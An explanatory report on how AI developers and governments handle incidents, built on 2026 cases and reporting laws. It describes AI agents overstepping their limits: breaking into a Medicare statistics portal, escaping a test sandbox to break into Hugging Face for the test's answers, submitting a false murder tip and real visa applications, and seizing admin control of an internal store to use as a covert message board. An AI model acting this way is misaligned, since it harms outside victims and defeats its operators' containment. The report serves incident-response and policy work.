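# Coordinating AI developers' incident response with government agencies when state capacity is overwhelmed

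## What a serious AI incident is, and who can do what about it

AI incident response means stopping an AI system that is causing harm, limiting the damage and restoring whatever the system disrupted. Developers and public authorities usually share this work. The developer, meaning the company that trains, tests or runs the system, can switch it off and read the logs of what it did. Public authorities have the legal powers and the duty to protect people. The two have had little practice working together. The first joint US government guidance on the subject came out in October 2026, and it is voluntary.

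Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal on its own) hacked into a statistics website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had set the agent to research medical spending as an internal test. The government's systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI found it only in August, while reviewing old test runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency. Documents that a minister tabled in parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, security staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and Australia's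 AI Safety Institute knew. OpenAI had the record of what its agent had done but depended on the agency to repair the website, and the agency did not know that anything was wrong with it.

### Control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near-misses

US officials would call this a control incident. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the October 2026 guidance from NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (the electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's official term for AI. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge of it. The limits can be explicit or implied. "Uninstructed" means that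 neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. An event can count even if it harms nobody outside the company. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for the most severe cases, in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic.

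The cybersecurity incident is an older idea. US law defines it as an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that breaks, or imminently threatens to break, security laws or policies. This definition concerns the computer system being targeted, while a control incident is defined by the AI that causes it, so one event can be both, as the Medicare breach was.

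The best-documented overlap came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment. The models found a way out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal. The incident was both a failure by OpenAI to contain its models and a break-in at Hugging Face.

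Each kind also occurs without the other. A 2022 breach at Medibank, an Australian health insurer, compromised the data of around 9.7 million current and former customers, but it was only a cybersecurity incident. In the reverse case, on 18 July 2026, a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. Anthropic was running an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was the police department's appeal for information. The tip went to spam. Police found no unauthorised access to their systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, so there was no cybersecurity incident.

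Whether the false tip was a control incident depends on how broadly one reads the word "implicit". The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would say the instructions implicitly banned inventing evidence in a murder case. Whether the incident was "significant" is harder to settle. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, while the police called the company's delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The three agencies have left a common severity score to future work, so for now each developer decides for itself what counts as significant.

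A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. OpenAI had one two months before the Hugging Face break-in. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the internet during a training run tried to make an internal software store fetch files it needed from there, but failed. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the same store, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In July agents used another flaw in the store as part of the Hugging Face break-in.

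### Misuse by human attackers

In a third kind of serious incident, a person uses an AI system to attack others, and the system follows the instructions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes six months of cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used its Claude models. Such attacks can endanger physical equipment as well as data. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were probing Siemens controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, using AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools.

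The definition of a control incident excludes misuse because the actions are instructed. It also excludes two less obvious cases: prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads, and backdoors, in which an attacker plants a secret trigger in the model itself. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the test to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. A security executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* calls the exclusion a blind spot, and for the victim it is one, since the intrusion looks the same either way. The distinction still matters to whoever has to end the incident, because a developer can shut down its own errant agent, while a human attacker who loses one account can open another or switch to a different model.

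Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model was behind the agent, or whose. It reported the intrusion to the police, as it would any other. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST now plans to revise its main incident-response guide and is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That division is sensible for a manual, but for the first four days Hugging Face could not have known that its incident belonged in both parts.

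### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three activities that people in the field often treat as one. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It is mostly voluntary, runs in every direction and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It usually goes only from company to government, and usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is containing the incident, reducing the harm and recovering, in real time and often with poor information.

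OpenAI's email to Services Australia does not fit neatly into any of these categories. OpenAI was notifying a government body, but as the victim, and the email went to an inbox for tips from the public. For near-misses, the Forum generally prefers voluntary sharing to formal reporting, because it thinks broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial notices. The worry is reasonable, but the Forum's own members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to file the reports, and its approach would not have required anyone to tell an authority about the failed attempt of 8 May.

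The Forum's most useful point is that a way to receive reports does not give anyone the capacity to act on them. Somebody has to read each report, check that it is true, find out who is responsible for the affected system and have the skill to fix it. Services Australia had the inbox, but nobody checked it more than once a day, and its staff then needed penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to confirm what the email described.

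CISA, whose job includes helping others respond to incidents, did no better in May 2026. A researcher found the agency's cloud access keys in a public code repository and sent nine notification emails that went unanswered. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), CISA learned of the leak when a reporter called. It then lost time because it had no response plan for a cloud incident and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys also took longer than the agency expected because its systems connect to those of so many partners. No AI agent was involved, and no adversary was moving at machine speed. SC Media's *One report, many missions*, an opinion piece on US reporting law, proposes judging the whole system by what CISA does after a report arrives. By that measure, a new legal duty to report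 achieves little without funding for staff to respond to the reports.

### Who holds which means

According to the Forum's brief, the affected developer's own teams mainly lead the response. They must lead on the AI system itself, because nobody else has the controls. The developer also has the logs and the people who understand how the model behaves. Once OpenAI's staff understood what had happened in July, they stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and within five days halted all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. A developer can do less about human misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reported that in an earlier case Anthropic banned the accounts involved, passed information to the authorities and built an automated screening tool. None of these measures works on a model that anyone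 can download and run on their own machines.

A developer also has no control over the victim's systems. The October guidance asks it to revoke only the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) it controls. The victim has to do the rest. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted the company about its own models' role, so the victim led the first part of that response.

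The victim's records matter just as much. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Neither company had enough evidence alone. Combining evidence in this way fails when victims do not know they were hacked. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests in 2026, and that two of them did not notice.

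Cloud providers and other online services make up a third group. They control rented computing power and customer accounts, though they are often neither the source nor the target of an incident. On their way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used four accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and another for storage. They also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's platform was not at fault, but if the agents had left a program running there, only Modal or its customer could have stopped it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said isolating a single machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services.

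Public authorities can do things that no company can. They can compel companies to act. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* notes that Anthropic disabled a new model after a security directive from the White House. Authorities can also investigate crimes and warn the public, as US agencies did about the Siemens controllers. Local governments run most of the police, fire and ambulance services. None of the agent incidents above required an ambulance, but one could be needed if an AI took unauthorised control of physical machinery, which the October guidance names as one form a control incident could take.

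These powers are spread across different organizations. The Australian taskforce on the Medicare breach brought together the Prime Minister's department, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. All six belong to one national government, and the developer was in another country. Australia could investigate and refer the matter to the police, but to get a quick answer, its prime minister had to contact OpenAI's chief executive. US emergency services bring separate organizations into one operation through the Incident Command System, a standard method with fixed roles and shared objectives, but no AI developer has an automatic place in it.

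### Four forms of overload

Responders are overloaded when they receive incidents faster than they can handle them, or when an incident requires skills or powers they lack. A single event can cause overload. It takes four forms, and hiring more people helps with only some of them.

- Too many incidents: four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, by TechRadar's count, and about half reached an outside party.
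- Missing skills: when Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions with commercial AI models, their safety filters mistook the responders for attackers and blocked the work, so the company had to find another model.
- Too little time: the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, about a third of the time that OpenAI's email lay unnoticed in Australia.
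- Missing legal power: Australia's taskforce has to ask whether existing law is fit for AI agents at all, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported, while the agreement that US technology leaders signed in September 2026 to police themselves is, in President Trump's words, "morally binding".

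## Notifying the authorities and those affected

When an AI system causes harm outside the company that runs it, the developer has to decide whom to tell, how soon, what to say while facts are missing, and how to correct its account later. The law settles few of these questions. The Medicare breach is the best-documented case of these decisions going wrong, because the records tabled in the Australian parliament include almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

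### The Medicare breach in full

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI wanted the model to use published statistics. Information Age reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

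After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of old test and training runs. Its security team had written up the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, and the company then investigated for four more weeks before telling the Australian government. In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the government received no formal notice for another week, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The notice was an email that arrived in Services Australia's public tips inbox at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September and described a "security vulnerability".

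In the email, OpenAI explained how the model had got in, offered a briefing and evidence, and said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports the responsible minister as saying that, even after the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time, after speaking to Altman.

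Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which also described activity at three other public bodies. In Victoria, agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. In New South Wales, a model had obtained configuration details and logs through a public crime-mapping tool. Attempts to get past access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare had failed. OpenAI also changed the earlier account of the Medicare incident, saying that the model had in fact retrieved credentials.

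The harm was small. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. But nobody in Canberra could have known this in June or in the first days after the email arrived.

### Whom to tell first

The developer should first notify the organisation whose system is at risk, because usually only that organisation can fix the vulnerability. In key practice 8 of their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. National Law Review notes that this includes third parties other than the final target, such as the outside services that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face. The developer should also give the affected party's responders a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did.

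Under practice 9, the developer first meets its legal duties, including any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA or law enforcement. It then volunteers details of control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI, the AI standards centre within NIST, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a report that described only the damaged system would read like any other hacking report. Notifying the public comes last, in practice 10, though The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want public details "as early as feasible" where disclosure is appropriate.

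This order is sensible for a break-in but needs to change when somebody could get hurt. If an agent has interfered with a hospital's equipment or a water plant's controls, the developer should call the operator and the local emergency services at once and notify the regulators afterwards.

OpenAI wrote to the right organisation in September, but it used Services Australia's public inbox, which was checked once a day. The agency also has a security operations centre that is staffed day and night. A developer should telephone until it reaches someone who can act, and should copy in the national cyber agency in case the victim does not answer. The developer should assume that nobody has read its message until a person acknowledges it.

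Potential victims can make themselves easier to notify. A security executive writing in TechRadar advises organisations to make sure AI developers can find them and to put notification terms in every contract with an AI supplier. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted stronger notification terms in contracts, as well as common formats for reports, according to ExecutiveGov. But contracts will not help much with the incidents described here, because an agent on the open internet can break into organisations that have never dealt with its developer. Those organisations would benefit more from publishing a telephone number for their security team.

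### Delay in detecting and delay in telling

Accounts of the Medicare breach usually give a single figure of 84 days from intrusion to notice, which combines two separate failures. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it. (These add up to 83 because the breach fell on 18 June in the United States and 19 June in Australia.) Services Australia then added a day and a half to the delay because it did not read its email.

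Nearly all of the delay in the case of the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police was in detection, though the case looks similar from outside. TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days. Anthropic found it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

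Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. According to TechRadar, Google publicly confirmed this roughly four months later. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If both figures are right, Google learned of the breach around July. The three companies may have heard before the public did.

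A reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer discovers the incident. A 15-day limit would have moved OpenAI's notice from 10 September to 27 August, and a 48-hour limit would have moved it to 14 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery or helped Philadelphia much. A deadline that starts at discovery even gives a careless company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it chose to search its old runs, and that search brought it a great deal of trouble. Deadlines should therefore be paired with a duty to monitor agents and review their records.

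Victims can also lose evidence when they are notified late. Organisations typically keep their audit logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. When OpenAI's email arrived, a victim with that policy would have had about a week left to save its records. After four months, those records would have been gone.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act are the only main reporting rules that already bind AI developers. New York's law takes effect at the beginning of 2027. CISA is still working on the final text of the US rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, according to SC Media. That rule will bind infrastructure operators, who may be victims of an AI agent.

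| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model (one of the most advanced) | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger to life, a police or public safety agency | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding |
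| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as in California | New York State, through a new office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Binding from the beginning of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Binding |
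| EU code of practice | The same incidents, for companies that have signed the code | The same authorities | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary to sign |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | A substantial cyber incident at a covered infrastructure operator | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Awaiting the final rule |

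Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour limit and start date as New York's. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out.

SB 53's reporting triggers matter more than its deadlines. They cover four kinds of incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from a loss of control and the other from someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic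 risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard. The Medicare breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could have complied with the law without reporting it to California.

Europe's definition is wider but less certain. It covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance is not binding. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. The code of practice gives its signatories firmer instructions, including a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The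 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says the code also requires reports to include a timeline, the harm done, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause.

### Proposals for shorter deadlines

In November 2026, a four-person expert panel advised California to shorten its reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and to widen the range of incidents that companies must report. The Legislature can take up bills when it returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. The wider range matters more than the shorter deadline, because a 48-hour deadline for incidents that have never happened would change very little.

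Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, published a stricter scheme a year earlier. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. Ortega argues that advanced AI may soon be able, like nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, to kill thousands of people within months at worst, so the US incident rules for those fields make good templates. The short deadline is meant to let the agency coordinate an emergency containment while containment is still possible.

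Ortega's trigger for notification is more original than the deadline. Before releasing a system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed no one. For example, if a company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur find security flaws, it would be an incident if one amateur found a flaw with the model's help.

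The scheme has two problems. First, it covers only systems that the developer has released to the public, although Ortega allows that it could in principle extend to internal ones. The models behind the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches were both in internal testing. Second, its trigger is broad enough to catch the near-misses that the Frontier Model Forum fears would overwhelm officials. Given the known numbers, that fear looks exaggerated for now. TechRadar's contributor thinks there were over 80 cases between July and October, far more than the developers disclosed. Even 80 works out at about five a week. A national agency with a small specialist staff could read that many reports, but it might not be able to investigate them all.

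On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Albanese has said that national AI standards, due by the end of the year, will set out a proper way to notify the government. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting.

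### The US federal position

Since September 2026 the White House has asked AI companies for much more openness but has passed no rule requiring it. The first step, that month, was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" agreement. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to four layers of controls and audits, but no court could enforce the promise.

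In October Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted it there repeatedly in May and August. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

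The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had set up that month, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

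The task force put one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting system. Michael is the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules) and other problems. It covers a much wider range of incidents than the NIST guidance, which deals with control incidents. CNA reported that at a meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The administration has not yet published a reporting form, deadline or telephone number.

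For now, "must immediately disclose" is only a demand from a group of advisers. The visa applications injured nobody and compromised no system, so California's law did not apply and there was no cybersecurity incident to report. Only the voluntary practices and the task force's demand covered them. A developer would still be unwise to ignore the demand, since the White House has other ways to put pressure on an AI company, including the kind of security directive that led Anthropic to disable a model.

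It is also unclear where a report should go. A US developer whose agent breaks into a power company might now contact the power company, CISA, the FBI, CAISI, the NSA and, before long, Michael's office. SC Media's opinion piece argues that a company should be able to file one complete report with CISA and rely on the government to pass it on. The piece is about cyber intrusions, but its argument is stronger for AI incidents, because the people who would fill in the extra forms are also the only ones who can read the model's logs.

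### What to say while facts are missing

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A victim can protect itself with very little information. Services Australia needed to know which server and which flaw were involved, and OpenAI knew both by 12 August. It waited because it wanted to finish its own investigation first, which is understandable, since early accounts are often wrong and retracting one is embarrassing.

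The invented message below, loosely based on the Medicare facts, shows what a developer could send within hours of discovering an intrusion.

> **Subject: URGENT. Our AI agent broke into your statistics portal. Please phone us now.**
>
> This is report 1, sent at 09:00 UTC on 4 March to your security operations centre and the national cyber agency. We are also phoning both of you. Our incident lead will answer day and night on [phone number]; please check that number against our website before you act on this message. We know that on 2 March, between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC, an AI agent we were testing ran commands on your public statistics server without being instructed to. It used a flaw in the reporting page that lets anyone run commands without a password. It read program files and wrote at least one file. We stopped the agent at 07:30 today and have kept its logs. We suspect the files it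 read contained passwords or keys, so please treat those as stolen. Other agents in the same test may have found the same flaw. We do not know whether the agent reached personal records or left a program running on your server, or whether anyone else has used the flaw. We have searched about a third of our logs. We need you to take the reporting page offline, replace every credential stored on that server, keep all your logs since 1 February and switch off automatic deletion. Please also give us a named engineer and a secure channel, and we will send the exact commands, times and network addresses within an hour. We will send our next report at 15:00 UTC today, even if we have learned nothing new. We will speak to you before we publish anything, unless other people are in danger.

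The subject line says that a break-in has already happened, which makes the email harder to leave until the next day. A tips inbox presumably receives many emails about a "security vulnerability", and staff sort them as routine. The email also includes a request to check the telephone number, because a criminal could send the same message to trick an agency into shutting down a service.

The line about credentials is the most important difference from OpenAI's email. "We found no evidence that the model accessed credentials" can mean that the company searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that it had barely started looking. A busy reader will tend to conclude that the credentials are safe, which was false in this case. If the company says how much of the record it has searched, the reader can judge how much weight to give the lack of evidence. The developer should recommend a precaution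 on suspicion alone when it takes little effort, as replacing a few passwords usually does.

### How to update

The developer should number and time-stamp each update and begin it with what has changed since the last one. If the developer was wrong, it should say so plainly: "In Report 1, we said we had no evidence of stolen credentials. We now know that the agent copied two." Staff who acted on the earlier report can then see what they have to redo without comparing the two versions themselves.

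The EU code's schedule of one update every four weeks suits a regulator following an investigation, but the people defending a system need updates every few hours until the developer has stopped the agent, and daily updates for a while afterward. The developer should promise a time for the next report and keep to it even when there is no news, because a victim who hears nothing cannot tell whether the investigation has stalled or the developer has found something terrible.

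Updates should also cover plans for public announcements. The Australian officials were worried about being caught out by an OpenAI announcement, which distracted them while they were still trying to learn what had happened. Agreeing on a date would have prevented this. The victim should not have an unlimited veto over announcements, because other organisations may be running the same vulnerable software and need the warning too.

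Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and gives them regular updates, and that it is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. The company has also promised a task force with independent Australian experts to focus on notification and coordination with the government, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

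### Legal protection for those who report

An incident report can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, which safeguards fell short and what the engineers knew at the time, all of which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. National Law Review, which notes that the October guidance does not mention legal privilege (the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court), advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is normal advice, but it could make reports slower and vaguer, when the agencies want them to be prompt and specific.

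The legal risks are growing. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents carried out. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The criminal risk is smaller. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and such a person is hard to identify when an agent acts by itself. In Australia the federal police did not open an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

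Existing legal protection for people and organizations that report incidents is patchy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 underpins the exchange of information about digital threats between US businesses and the government. CNA explains that it also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The act will expire in December 2026 unless Congress extends it. Even if extended, it would fit AI incidents badly because it deals with cybersecurity threats, not incidents such as a false murder tip or a stray visa application. The Super Intelligence Force has discussed ways for critical-infrastructure operators to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. This would help some victims, but it would not cover AI developers, who are the most likely to incriminate themselves by reporting.

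There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits has kept developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI attributed its month of silence to its unfinished investigation, and Anthropic volunteered the visa episode during the FTC's inquiry. Companies may have stayed silent about other incidents without outsiders knowing. Even if developers need some legal protection, full immunity would be bad for the public, because a developer could let its agents act unchecked on other people's computers and then escape liability by reporting it.

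A better arrangement protects the report but not the underlying facts. Under the 2022 critical-infrastructure act, a court already cannot admit as evidence a report that the act requires, or papers that a company created only to prepare it, but plaintiffs can still obtain the underlying logs and emails. An SC Media article argues that the protection should still apply when CISA passes the report to other agencies. Australia also expects to give companies that report on time some protection, in its case from penalties under its planned rules. It is considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches, possibly including an offence of failing to prevent AI misconduct. Protection from penalties gives companies little reason to report unless they would otherwise be penalised for staying silent.

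Employees and contractors need protection too, because they may know about an incident before the company admits it. California's panel wants to extend the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. Covering contractors matters because the first people to notice an incident may work for a different firm. The Gemini hacks, for example, happened in an outside laboratory's test.

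### Telling the government before the public

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a discovery that required a different order of notification. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies test for such abilities on purpose, so this was not a control incident. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency acted first in public, urging the owners and suppliers of national-security systems on 2 December to speed up their move to newer encryption. In their disclosure three days later, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

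In the Medicare case, one agency ran the faulty server and could take it offline within days of hearing about it, so each week of silence left the hole open without protecting anyone. A flaw in widely used cryptography has millions of victims and can't be repaired quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic expect their own migration to take until the first half of 2027, even on an accelerated schedule, and a detailed announcement would have helped attackers long before most defenders could respond. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites the news site Axios on the dilemma of how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. The companies published the remedy and kept the weakness secret. That seems right, provided that the secret doesn't leak and nobody else makes the same discovery. The companies themselves say that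 American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

The drawback is that outsiders have to take the companies' word for how they behaved. The companies say in their statement that they reported "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so nobody without access to their records can tell whether that means two days or two months. Outsiders have less reason to trust them after the summer's delays. The companies could give the dates to an independent auditor now and publish them once the vulnerable systems are out of use.

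## Stopping the AI system and preserving the evidence

When a developer learns that its agents are causing harm, it has to stop them without destroying the record of what they did. OpenAI had three chances to do this around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. On 27 June 2026 it let the test continue. On 5 July it stepped in but resumed testing two days later, and it did not shut the test down until 20 July.

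### The Hugging Face incident in full

According to OpenAI's technical report, the first warnings came around 26 May, when an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents through the company's internal software store. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

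Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt store running within six hours. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board, although the responders on 27 June had found it. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

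The break-in at Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face caught it with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company could see which commands the intruder ran and which credentials it took, but not who was behind the break-in. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters investigation, Hugging Face had called the FBI before receiving OpenAI's alert.

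OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, told Reuters that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July, but he may not have been counting this enquiry.) If Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its records by 17 July, the companies could have solved the case three days sooner by comparing technical notes.

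On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking the company's own systems. Staff did not yet connect the attack with Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders saved copies of the files that the agents had stored on an outside account before removing them. The files happened to contain Hugging Face credentials, which prompted the call that linked the two investigations.

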